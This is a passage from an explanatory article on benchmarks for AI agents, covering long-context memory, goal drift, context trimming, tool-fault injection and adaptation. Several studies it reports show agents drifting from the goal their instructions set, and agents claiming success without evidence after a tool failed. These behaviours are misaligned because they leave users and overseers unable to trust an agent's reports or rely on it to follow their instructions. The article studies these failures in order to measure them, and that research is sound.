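| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Results after two edits did not always predict later results. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same at that point but ended 16 points apart. The main exception to these losses was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

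Each edit takes place in a new session without the model's earlier answers, so the model can't condition on a history of its own mistakes as in the running sum. It does still receive the document it has already damaged. The losses also shrink over time, whereas errors in the running sum became more frequent. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the last. Most of the documents have fewer than ten edits, so later round trips repeat earlier ones, and perhaps those edits had already done most of their damage.

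In the main experiment the models had no tools and wrote out whole files, so it tested models more than agents. Laban and colleagues also gave four models a harness for reading and writing files and running code. All four scored lower with it, by 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models still mostly rewrote whole files instead of editing them with code. The researchers describe their harness as basic, so a better one might reverse this result.

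### Finding a fact seen long ago

To test whether an agent remembers facts, a task needs a detail that appears early, matters later and is hard to get anywhere else. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) creates such details by splitting web tasks in two. For example, the agent looks for hotels near a particular airport in the first half, and the user asks for restaurants near "that airport" in the second.

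Between the two halves, the team inserts records of unrelated web tasks until the context reaches a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. They leave out any task that the second request could also refer to, because an agent could then reasonably pick the wrong airport. They also move the browser to the last page of the last inserted task, so the agent can't tell the right website from the open page.

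Without inserted tasks, o4-mini completed 46.2% of the second halves and GPT-4.1 completed 44.4%. At 150,000 tokens, o4-mini fell to 21.2% and GPT-4.1 to 2.7%. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72% of its runs. Agents that failed in this way often continued with the last inserted task. In one case, the user wanted the map of an amusement park, but the agent kept looking for restaurants.

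An agent can also remember only part of what it needs. In a test by Chung and colleagues, one agent returned to the correct cruise company's website but forgot both the port and the destination, so it ran a general search and stopped. The run failed because the agent had to complete a list of key steps, which averaged 4.5 per task. It would have passed if they had checked only whether the agent returned to the right website.

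These models are now old, and not all of their failures came from the inserted text. The team had selected 56 tasks that an agent built on Claude 3.5 or 3.7 had already completed as single, undivided tasks, yet success rates were only 40–50% even without the inserted text. The tests also ran on live websites, which change between runs.

Inserted records are also unusual because the agent never chose to read them. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) instead lengthens the context by adding material to the environment. In one task, an agent has to find all of a student's final exams on Canvas, a teaching platform, and in emails, and list them in a spreadsheet by starting time. The instruction is the same at every context length, but a program adds courses, announcements and emails, some of them irrelevant, so the agent has to read more as it explores.

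A script measures the size of an environment by calling the tools, collecting everything an agent would need to read and counting the tokens. The benchmark has 15 tasks, each in five versions at every size, for 75 samples per size. An agent succeeds if it passes a check of the final state. This table gives the success rates in percent.

| Size in tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | MiniMax-M2.1 | GLM-4.7 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
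|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 69.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| 16K | 84.0 | 70.7 | 57.3 | 80.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 56.0 |
| 32K | 84.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| 64K | 65.3 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 25.3 |
| 96K | 45.3 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| 128K | 34.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| 256K | 14.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

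With 75 samples, a gap of a few points between two models could easily be chance, but the decline is far too large for that. Some of the decline clearly comes from failing to carry facts forward. In one run, the agent correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

Other factors also affect the results. More courses can mean more exams to enter, and so more chances to make a mistake. The models also have different context limits, 130,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 200,000 for Claude Opus 4.5. When a run exceeds the limit, the harness cuts off the oldest text, so some facts the models were meant to remember were no longer in their context.

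Agents also stopped looking too soon. Above 96,000 tokens, most models made hardly any more tool calls, even though there was more to read. In one shop task, an agent fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found none that met the conditions, and stopped. It never saw the other products, so the problem wasn't forgetting.

### Obeying an early instruction

An agent has to follow a standing instruction at every step it applies to, whereas it may need a fact only once. One LOCA-bench task required agents to record their results in an existing file without changing the column names. One agent never opened the file to check the names and made up its own. Zeng and colleagues found that agents missed explicit requirements like this more often as the context grew.

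An instruction is a harder test when something in the environment favours breaking it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. The agent manages a fictional company's investments. Its instructions give it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives emails and news articles that contain arguments for the opposite goal, profit, but no direct order to change.

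The stocks fall into two groups, one suited to each goal, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following. The drift score for purchases is

*D* = *φ*_b − *φ*_e

where *φ* is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks suited to its assigned goal, *b* is a baseline run without pressure and *e* is the run under test. If the agent invests 80% of its money in the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. Arike and colleagues ran each condition with 20 random seeds.

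When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted under pressure. Agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other completely.

That result may not show that the agents were still consulting the instruction. An agent that buys the right stocks in the first quarter can keep buying them by copying its earlier purchases. Arike and colleagues removed this shortcut in a second experiment. The instructions tell the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to reducing emissions, and to return to that goal when the fund reaches a certain size. By then, the context may contain 64 quarters of profit-seeking trades, or about 90,000 tokens, and the agent has to reverse that pattern to follow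 its instructions.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs. Measuring only purchases would have missed its drift on another instruction, which was to sell the high-emission stocks it already owned. On a measure of those sales, where 1 is the worst possible score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.72 with the longest profit phase and added pressure.

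To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly all cases, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. In another version, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of these replies, as if the agent were copying them. When they emptied the context but left the investments as they were, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase, so a more complicated portfolio was not the cause.

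This looks similar to self-conditioning, because the agent's record of its own behaviour did more harm than length alone. The evidence is weaker, however, because most correlations in the random-text experiment were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive. The four models date from 2024, so the scores no longer describe current agents. The design is still useful because an agent has to change its behaviour to pass.

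### What summarising and trimming change

A harness that shortens the context changes what all of these tests measure. If it deletes old tool results, a memory test becomes a test of whether the agent looks the fact up again. If it replaces the history with a summary, the result depends on whether the summary includes the fact. If it repeats the policy before every action, the agent no longer has to remember an instruction from much earlier in the task. And if it removes the agent's old answers, it also removes the errors that cause self-conditioning.

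*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of managing the context, including its own. The comparison used 168 AppWorld tasks, 95 office tasks from OfficeBench and 40 telephone-support tasks from the successor to τ-bench. These are the success rates in percent with Claude Sonnet 5.

| What the model sees | AppWorld | OfficeBench | Telephone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 43.5 | 63.2 | 75.0 |
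| The last five steps | 42.9 | 57.9 | 72.5 |
| Four earlier steps found by a search, plus the latest | 11.9 | 49.5 | 42.5 |
| A history with about 70% of the text deleted (LLMLingua-2) | 21.4 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| A version compressed by a language model (ACON) | 70.2 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Earlier steps chosen by a trained model (AGORA) | 55.4 | 49.5 | 62.5 |
| Tool results trimmed to what the agent is looking for (SWE-Pruner) | 79.2 | 62.1 | 70.0 |
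| Short notes plus selected records (CarryOn) | 79.8 | 69.5 | 75.0 |

On AppWorld, the same model completed between 12% and 80% of the same tasks, depending on which text was kept. Keeping everything scored far below the best method, but keeping the wrong parts scored much lower still. Deleting most of the text did badly on AppWorld but came first on telephone support, so a tester can't assume that a method that works on one set of tasks is harmless on another.

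CarryOn has the agent keep a short note of what it has done, what remains and what comes next, while a small trained model picks out exact records from earlier tool results. In one payment task, the agent found its user's coworkers at step 9 and needed their account details at step 33. The success rate on AppWorld fell from 79.8% to 66.1% without the notes, and to 76.2% with the notes but only the most recent records. On these tasks, the notes made more difference than the model's choice of records.

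Averaged over three models and all three benchmarks, agents succeeded on 75.7% of tasks with CarryOn, 69.0% with SWE-Pruner and 62.4% with the full history. CarryOn's developers ran these tests themselves, trained its selector separately for each benchmark and ran each setting once. With Claude Sonnet 5, CarryOn solved one more of AppWorld's 168 tasks than SWE-Pruner did. In the telephone-support set, one task changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

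In LOCA-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 38.7% of tasks at 128,000 tokens with no context management. Deleting old tool results (40.0%) or summarising the history (36.0%) made little difference, while a tool for saving notes in files raised the success rate to 44.0%. The highest rate, 49.3%, came from letting the model write programs that call the tools and return only the final result. Such a program can go through every page of a shop's catalogue without putting the catalogue in the context. This improves the agent but avoids much of the long reading that LOCA-bench is meant to test.

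The same methods don't suit every model. The note-saving tool helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 10.7% to 8.0%. In AgentLongBench, several memory systems built on a Qwen3 model generally did worse than the same model with the full record. Fang and colleagues suggest that summaries and searches lose some of the feedback, all of which matters in the guessing game. Trimming probably works best when most of the history is irrelevant.

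Some harnesses do almost all of the state tracking for the agent. In Ma, Huang and colleagues' *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a manager keeps a written record of the task's state and gives one subtask at a time to an agent with a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect the environment but not change it, then checks the result before the manager updates the record. All three roles normally use the same model. With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 80.7% of the tasks in WeaveBench, a set of computer tasks, up from 51.8%. However, the score no longer measures how well one agent would keep track of state over a single long run.

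Testers can find out whether the model or the harness lost information by saving the exact text the model receives before each action. Suppose the agent was told that someone uses a wheelchair, but it offers room 31, which isn't accessible. If the saved text doesn't mention the wheelchair, the harness removed that fact or the summary left it out. If the text does mention it, the model received the fact but didn't use it.

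## Testing recovery from tool failures

The memory tests used working tools. To test recovery, a tester makes a tool fail on purpose, a technique software engineers call fault injection. A program sits between the agent and its tools, lets most calls through, and answers selected calls itself with an error message or false data.

The agent then has to notice that something is wrong and find a way to finish the task anyway. Either part can be easy or very hard depending on the fault, so the same model can score very differently on two fault-injection tests.

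### Choosing the fault

The tester decides whether the fault is explicit, like an error message, or silent, like a false price, and whether it is transient or permanent. A transient fault disappears when the agent repeats the call, while a permanent one lasts for the rest of the run.

Faults can occur at random or at a fixed point. *Bench2Robust* (2026) uses both and controls them separately. Each call has a 60% chance of a clean result, with at most five random faults per run and no more than two in a row on the same tool. The tester can also block a tool for the whole run, so that every call to it fails. Without the limits on random faults, an unlucky series of them would look like a permanent failure.

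Random faults also give each agent a different test, because an agent that makes more calls encounters more faults. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses faults that testers can replay, in 6,800 tasks. It limits steps, calls and retries, which penalises an agent that repeats a call until it works.

The last choice is whether to leave the agent another route to its goal. If there is one, the test measures whether the agent can change its plan. If there isn't, the agent should stop and report that it can't finish the task, which many benchmarks can't reward. *Bench2Robust* uses impossible tasks only for training, because the benchmarks it builds on give no credit for stopping.

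Testers also need to know how the harness handles errors. If it automatically retries failed calls, it may get past a transient fault before the error reaches the model, and the test then measures the harness's retry rule rather than the model's ability to recover.

### Four ways for the room search to fail

In the hotel example, the agent searches for rooms from 15 to 17 May. The search should return room 9 on the ground floor at €260 and room 31 on the third floor at €230. Suppose the agent can also read the hotel's room calendar, which shows the free rooms and their prices.

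| Fault | What the search returns | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and transient | First "service temporarily unavailable", then the correct list | Search again and offer room 9 |
| Explicit and permanent | "This feature has been discontinued", every time | Stop searching and read the calendar |
| Silent and transient | First room 9 at −€260, then the correct list | Notice that a price can't be negative, and search again before making an offer |
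| Silent and permanent | "Rooms found: 2" above an empty list, every time | Notice the contradiction, try once more, then read the calendar |

The agent can't work around either permanent fault without the calendar. It should leave the guest's booking unchanged and tell her that it can't check for free rooms. It shouldn't tell her that the hotel is full, although the empty list makes that an easy mistake.

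The agent can safely repeat the search because a search changes nothing. If the booking update times out, however, the change may have gone through before the connection failed. The agent should read the booking first and repeat the update only if the record still shows the old dates.

After a tool fails, an agent may report success without evidence. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 100 tasks. It fixes the failed tool result in advance, so the agent's choice of tools can't affect the score, and then checks whether the agent's report claims more than the evidence supports. Some versions of the tasks add pressure from the user.

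### Making sure that every agent meets the fault

An agent that reads the calendar first will never notice that the search is broken, so it will pass the test without recovering from anything. Zhu, Ma and colleagues designed ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (2026), to prevent this.

The team designs the structure of each task first and writes its wording last. A language model picks tools from a set of 270 simulated ones and arranges them in a graph without loops, where each node is a tool call and each arrow passes data from one call to a later one. A program then lists every valid route through the graph, using groups of tools that can replace one another. Next, a language model turns the graph into a user's request. As a check, another model reconstructs the graph from the request alone, and the team keeps the task only if the two graphs match.

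ToolMaze has 100 tasks at each of four levels:

- a single route, about five calls long;
- a step where one tool can be replaced by another tool or by a short series of tools;
- a step where one series of tools can replace another series;
- several such steps in one task, with about 11 calls and six valid routes on average.

The fault applies to a group of interchangeable tools, so whichever one the agent calls first will fail and the others will work. In the hotel example, an agent that starts with the search finds it broken but can use the calendar, and vice versa. At the fourth level, each step with alternative tools can produce one fault.

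Zhu and colleagues prepare the false responses in advance, so every model that encounters a given fault receives the same response. Each of the 400 base tasks has five versions, one without a fault and one for each of the four fault types, making 2,000 instances. Because every fault type uses the same tasks, a difference in results between fault types can't be due to one type having harder tasks.

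### Calculating recovery rate and recovery cost

The success rate alone doesn't measure recovery, since an agent can recover from a fault and then fail for another reason. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measure

recovery rate = (runs that met the fault and recovered) / (runs that met the fault)

A run counts as recovered, even if the agent doesn't complete the task, when the agent successfully retries after a temporary fault, switches to another approach, or stops because the task has become impossible.

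Their second measure, recovery cost, penalises wasted calls. For a run that met the fault,

cost = 1 − (*c*\* / max(*c*, *c*\*)) × *S*

where *c* is the number of tool calls from the first faulty response to the end, *c*\* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and *S* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. A perfect recovery costs 0 and a failed run costs 1. The overall recovery cost is the average over all runs, and a run that never met the fault counts as 0.

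In these five invented runs, the first room search returns a temporary error. The agent then needs two more calls, one to search again and one to update the booking, so *c*\* is 2.

| Run | What the agent does | Met the fault | Recovered | Completed the task | *c* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches again and books room 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Rereads the reservation and the policy, searches again and books room 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 0.5 |
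| 3 | Searches again and books room 31 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Tells the guest that the hotel is full | Yes | No | No | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Looks up the wrong guest and never searches | No | – | No | – | 0 |

The success rate is 2/5, or 40%. The recovery rate is 3/4, or 75%, because it excludes run 5, which never encountered the fault. The recovery cost is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.5. Excluding run 5 would raise it to 0.625.

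Run 5 shows that an agent can lower its measured cost by failing before it reaches the fault. This flaw affects the published scores. Under silent permanent faults, Qwen3.5-35B completed fewer tasks than GLM-5.1 (4.5% compared with 8.5%) and recovered slightly less often, yet its recovery cost was much lower (68% compared with 89%). On the single-route tasks, the published rates imply that only 78 of Qwen's 100 runs reached the fault, compared with 93 of GLM's. It is safer to average the cost over only the runs that reached the fault, and to report how many did.

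### How much each fault lowers success

Zhu and colleagues ran nine models with two prompts. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request. The second adds a warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data, along with instructions to consider whether each result makes sense and to stop and explain if a necessary step is impossible. This table gives success rates in percent for six of the models. In cells with two numbers, the first is without the warning and the second is with it.

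| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 / 76 | 27 / 40 | 6 / 28 | 6 / 25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 60 / 66 | 33 / 37 | 8 / 15 | 9 / 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 / 65 | 30 / 43 | 7 / 43 | 9 / 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 / 71 | 35 / 47 | 12 / 26 | 10 / 20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 37 / 44 | 23 / 25 | 10 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
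| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 | 42 / 49 | 19 / 24 | 3 / 10 | 2 / 6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the nine when nothing went wrong, but without the warning it completed only about 6% of tasks under silent faults. Calling the same tool again would have been enough to recover from a silent transient fault, but the agents mostly didn't retry, because they had accepted the false data.

The warning improved almost every score, but not only by making agents more alert. On the single-route tasks, an agent can succeed under a permanent fault only by stopping, which the standard prompt never mentions as an option. With the warning, Gemini's success on these tasks under explicit permanent faults rose from 9% to 60%, probably in part because it learned what the test counts as correct. That can't explain Gemini's rise from 7% to 43% across all tasks under silent transient faults, where the agent never needs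 to stop.

A warning could also make agents distrust good data. Zhu and colleagues write that they used it only in runs with faults, but their tables also list a fault-free score beside the warning results. For every model, that score is within 3.5 percentage points of the fault-free score without the warning. If those fault-free runs included the warning, it did little harm when the tools worked.

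Even with the warning, agents recovered far less often from silent faults than from explicit ones. For transient faults, the average recovery rate was about 81% when the fault was explicit and 28% when it was silent. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% and 18%. Averaged over transient and permanent faults, the gap was 37 percentage points. The gap was smaller for permanent faults because agents often failed to recover even from explicit ones.

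Recovery was easiest at the second level, where the agent could often replace one tool with another. It was harder on tasks with only one route, and it also got harder as the alternatives became longer and more numerous.

Zhu and colleagues also found that recovery improved less with model size than success without faults did. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the success rate without faults rose by 17.9 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.9. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that larger models don't automatically gain.

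This conclusion is based on six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from four developers, who trained them differently. The two Qwen3.5 models allow a closer comparison because they come from the same developer. One is more than ten times as large as the other, yet without faults the smaller one completed 41.5% of tasks and the larger one 42.0%. The trend therefore seems to come mainly from differences between developers' models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size.

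### Finding a longer way round

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent search for its tools, whereas ToolMaze shows them from the start. The benchmark has 327 shopping tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent finds tools by describing what it has or what it needs. For example, it can ask for a tool that takes an order number, or for one that returns a refund status. Each search returns at most 30 tools. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine tool calls, and a run ends after 100 turns.

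The tools convert one kind of information into another, so a program can work out every valid sequence of calls. The researchers choose tools that lie on these routes and block them. When the agent's search would have found a blocked tool, it finds a replacement of one of three kinds:

- an explicit failure, which returns an error such as "endpoint unavailable";
- a silent failure, which returns a useless value, such as "tuna" for the refund status;
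- a misleading tool, which works but does something else, such as looking up the order status.

At least one route always remains open, so every task stays solvable, and all models face the same blocked tools.

GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the tasks correctly when no tools were blocked, about 30% when only one route was left, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. The last figure reflects the length of the route as well as the model's ability to recover. A long route is harder to find and follow even if no tool fails, and when nothing was blocked, accuracy still fell as the shortest solution got longer. To separate the two effects, a tester could remove the blocked tools completely, instead of replacing them with broken ones, and leave only the long route. Any further drop in accuracy with the broken tools in place would come from the failures.

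Liu and colleagues did separate the effects of the three kinds of replacement by blocking the same tools each time and changing only how the replacements behaved. Silent failures gave the lowest accuracy for all four models they tested this way, which agrees with ToolMaze's results.

They also tracked what agents did with the false results when all three kinds were mixed. After a silent failure, agents used the returned value in a later call in 42% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 56%. They never did this with an error message, but they sometimes continued along the failed route by searching for tools that needed the information the broken tool should have returned. Agents rarely chose misleading tools, which made up at most 3% of the replacements that any model called, probably because their names and descriptions made them easy to spot.

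Agents also gave up on tasks they could have solved. The prompt said that every task had a solution, but GPT-5.4 ended about 81% of its failed runs under blocking by saying that it couldn't find or verify the answer.

### Diagnosis or persistence?

An agent might fail because it doesn't understand what went wrong, or because it doesn't try for long enough. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, compared the two explanations using their benchmark, ToolBench-X. It has 1,106 tasks and five kinds of fault, which would look like this in the hotel:

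- specification drift: the search now expects a "check-in date" where its documentation says "arrival date";
- invocation error: software between the agent and the search drops the departure date from a correct call;
- execution failure: the search times out;
- output drift: the price arrives as text inside another field;
- cross-source conflict: the search and the calendar list different rooms.

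Every task has a recovery path. The team automatically ran the path for each candidate task to confirm that it led to the correct answer, and people also reviewed the tasks.

The best of the 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 41.0%. The average success rate ranged from 58% for output drift to about 26% for invocation errors. Unlike in ToolMaze, different kinds of fault appear in different tasks, so some of this range may come from differences between the tasks.

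To find out what was limiting the agents, Tian and colleagues ran five models on 200 tasks under four conditions. Success was roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher with working tools than with faults. In the other two conditions, agents that had failed got another chance. Ten extra rounds without explanation raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short description of the problem raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with the description.

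This is good evidence that diagnosis is the larger problem, at least for these faults, because the agents could usually carry out a recovery once they knew what was wrong. *PlanBench-XL* supports the same conclusion. When its researchers told agents up to five times to continue after a wrong answer, most models gained less than 5 percentage points. In both experiments, someone had to know that the answer was wrong before the agent got another chance, so an agent working alone would get neither gain.

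Counting retries doesn't measure how well an agent recovers either, because a retry fixes a timeout but not a renamed field. In ToolBench-X, models most often reacted to the first failed call by trying the same tool again, doing so in 44% to 76% of cases. Both strong and weak models had high retry rates.

Final accuracy can also include runs in which the agent never encountered a tool failure. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite made only 0.77 tool calls for every tool listed in a task, so it must have skipped some tools, possibly including faulty ones. ToolBench-X does not report a recovery rate that excludes such runs.

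### Why random faults can seem harmless

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. When the researchers injected faults at a rate of 20%, most models succeeded almost as often as they did without faults.

A 20% failure rate is easier to handle than it sounds. Suppose each call has an independent 20% chance of failing with an error message, and the agent tries each call up to three times. All three attempts fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so an agent that needs five successful calls gets stuck about 4% of the time. A simple retry loop in the harness would do equally well. In about 33% of five-call tasks (0.8⁵), no call fails on the first attempt, so the agent has nothing to recover from.

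ToolMaze places faults on steps required to complete the task. Half of the faults are permanent, so retrying won't help. Half are silent, so the agent may see no reason to retry.

Studies also use different measures. A comparison of success with and without faults includes runs in which the agent met no fault, while a recovery rate counts only runs in which it met one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes an earlier study that instead injects silent errors into a calculator and measures whether the agent detects them.

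ToolMaze's results look much more like those of Rabanser and colleagues if we count only its explicit transient faults and use the same kind of comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 97% of its fault-free success without any warning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 98% with one. Under silent transient faults, Claude kept only 36% even with the warning. Both studies can be right, because agents are often good at repeating a call that visibly failed and bad at noticing false data. The results still differ somewhat, since Claude kept only 64% without the warning, even under explicit transient faults.

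### Is it fair to test an agent with a fault it cannot detect?

Suppose the room search lists room 9 as free at €260, but another guest has already taken it. The result looks normal, so an agent with no other source of information can't do better than offer the room, and a failed run doesn't measure its ability to recover. A tester might still run this case to find out how much damage one false record can do, but should report the result separately from the recovery results.

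If the agent can read the calendar, it is less clear whether the test is fair. An agent that checks every result twice would catch the error but would also double the number of calls in runs where nothing is wrong. The test is fair if the agent has a reason to check, such as a policy that requires it to confirm a room in the calendar before offering it. A check is also reasonable after an important change. For example, if the update tool returns a confirmation but the booking still has the old dates, the agent can find out by reading the booking once.

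Zhu and colleagues avoid most of these cases by requiring the language model that writes ToolMaze's false data to make errors that are detectable by common sense or basic logic alone. Examples include a negative price, a total of ten items above a list of two, a record updated before it was created, and Tokyo's weather returned for a query about Beijing. Low scores under these faults are hard to excuse if the model writing the data followed this rule.

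As a different safeguard, ToolBench-X includes a tested recovery path for every task. This proves that an agent could reach the answer, but the task's builder already knows where the fault is, and the agent needs some sign of it too. If the search and the calendar disagree, for example, the agent can see that one of them is wrong but may not be able to tell which. The reviewers therefore also removed or revised tasks with more than one plausible answer.

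Common sense can also mislead an agent. In one of the faults ToolMaze tests, a tool's output contradicts general knowledge, for instance by placing Beijing in the wrong time zone, and the agent should distrust the tool. In 750 of the 1,000 tasks in *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), however, a tool returns a value, such as a company's share price, that differs from what the model has probably memorised, and the agent should use the tool's value. The other 250 tasks need no tool, and the agent should answer directly.

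In ToolFailBench, the agent makes its tool call and then answers, so the benchmark doesn't test recovery, but it does show how readily models accept surprising results. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its value correctly in 86% of the tasks that needed one. In most of the others it never called the tool, and it ignored a returned value in less than 2%. Accepting a surprising result is right when a share price has changed, but it is a weakness when the data is false.

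An agent that rejected every surprising result would do well on ToolMaze's silent faults and badly on ToolFailBench. A recovery test therefore needs surprising results that are true as well as ones that are false. In one version of the hotel test, the search could return room 9 at −€260. In another, it could return the same room at €26, with a note about a last-minute offer that also appears in the hotel's policy. Repeating the search in the second version would waste one call, which is a smaller mistake than refusing to offer the guest the room.

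## Testing adaptation when the situation changes, and when to stop or ask

A plan can fail even when every tool works. Suppose the room search correctly lists room 9 as free at ten o'clock, and another guest books it five minutes later. The agent must then notice the change, work out how much of its plan still holds, and decide what to do next. Four kinds of surprise could test this in the hotel.

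| Surprise | Example | How the agent could learn of it | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled event | Another guest books room 9 | A notification, a new search or a rejected update | Search again and make a new offer |
| Changed rule | From noon, every change costs €30 | A notice from the hotel or a second look at the policy | Tell the guest about the fee before changing anything |
| Revised request | The guest now wants three nights | Her next message | Search the new dates, still for the ground floor |
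| Hidden rule | The system rejects all Sunday arrivals, but no document mentions this | A pattern in the rejections | Stop offering Sunday arrivals |

A revised request reaches the agent as an ordinary message, so it tests only how the agent responds to the change. When someone else books the room, the agent may have to check again to find out. A hidden rule may stay the same throughout the run, but the agent should change its behaviour as it gathers evidence about the rule.

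### Timing the change and measuring the delay

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone where surprise events happen at a set time, or at a set interval after another event, whatever the agent is doing. This is realistic, but a fast agent may finish the task before an event that happens when a slow agent is only halfway through.

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead ties each change to a condition. A trigger has a condition *c*, which depends on the state and on the time or place, and an effect *e*. As soon as *c* is true, the software applies *e* to the environment. In the hotel, *c* could be "the agent has offered room 9" and *e* could be "another guest books room 9". Every agent that makes the offer then loses the room at the same point in its work.

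The tester also decides how the agent learns of a change. In Gaia2, a notification policy determines which events the harness adds to the context before the model's next action. By default, it passes on important events and filters out minor ones. With fewer notifications, the test depends more on whether the agent checks for changes itself.

To measure how quickly an agent adapts, a tester can record three moments: when the change happens, when the first evidence of it enters the context, and when the agent first acts in a way that fits the new situation. This gives two delays:

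discovery delay = *t*(evidence) − *t*(change)

response delay = *t*(response) − *t*(evidence)

Suppose another guest books room 9 just after the agent's sixth action. The agent offers the room in action 7, tries to book it in action 8 and gets an error, tries again in action 9, and searches for another room in action 10. Its discovery delay and response delay are both two actions. If the harness had announced the other booking at once, the discovery delay would have been zero.

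When an agent never responds to a change, the run has no response delay. Leaving these runs out of the average would make a poor agent look quick, so a tester should report how many there were.

The same task also needs a version without the change. An agent that searches again before every booking will seem to respond instantly to a change, but it would have searched again anyway. The unchanged version also measures how hard the task is on its own. *CostBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, changes prices and blocks tools during the task. Even without these events, GPT-5 matched the cheapest plan in less than 75% of the hardest tasks. Only the further drop when these events occur can count as a failure to adapt.

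### When time passes while the agent thinks

Gaia2 has 800 scenarios written by people, plus 320 variations with added noise or other agents. The phone has 12 apps and 101 tools. In one scenario, the user plans to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and asks the agent to update the calendar if she suggests another property or time. Her reply arrives later as a scheduled event.

A program checks every action that changes the phone's data against a list of required actions, including their order and timing, but the agent can read data without limit. On 450 runs that people had graded by hand, the program matched their grades 98% of the time, while a language-model judge working alone matched them 72% of the time. Only 53% of the runs that the judge accepted were correct.

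Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times. This table gives success rates in percent for some of the models, with the amount of reasoning in brackets. "Execution" means long tasks without surprises, "ambiguity" means tasks where the agent should ask the user to clarify, and "time" means tasks with deadlines.

| Model | Execution | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
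| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 in every column except the last. The phone's clock keeps running while the model writes, so long reasoning can use up the time for the task. In one scenario, the agent must message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. When the team removed the model's thinking time from the clock, GPT-5 (high) rose from 0% to 34.4% on these tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure. The harness may also contribute, since it allows only one tool call at a time and some tasks need several actions almost at once.

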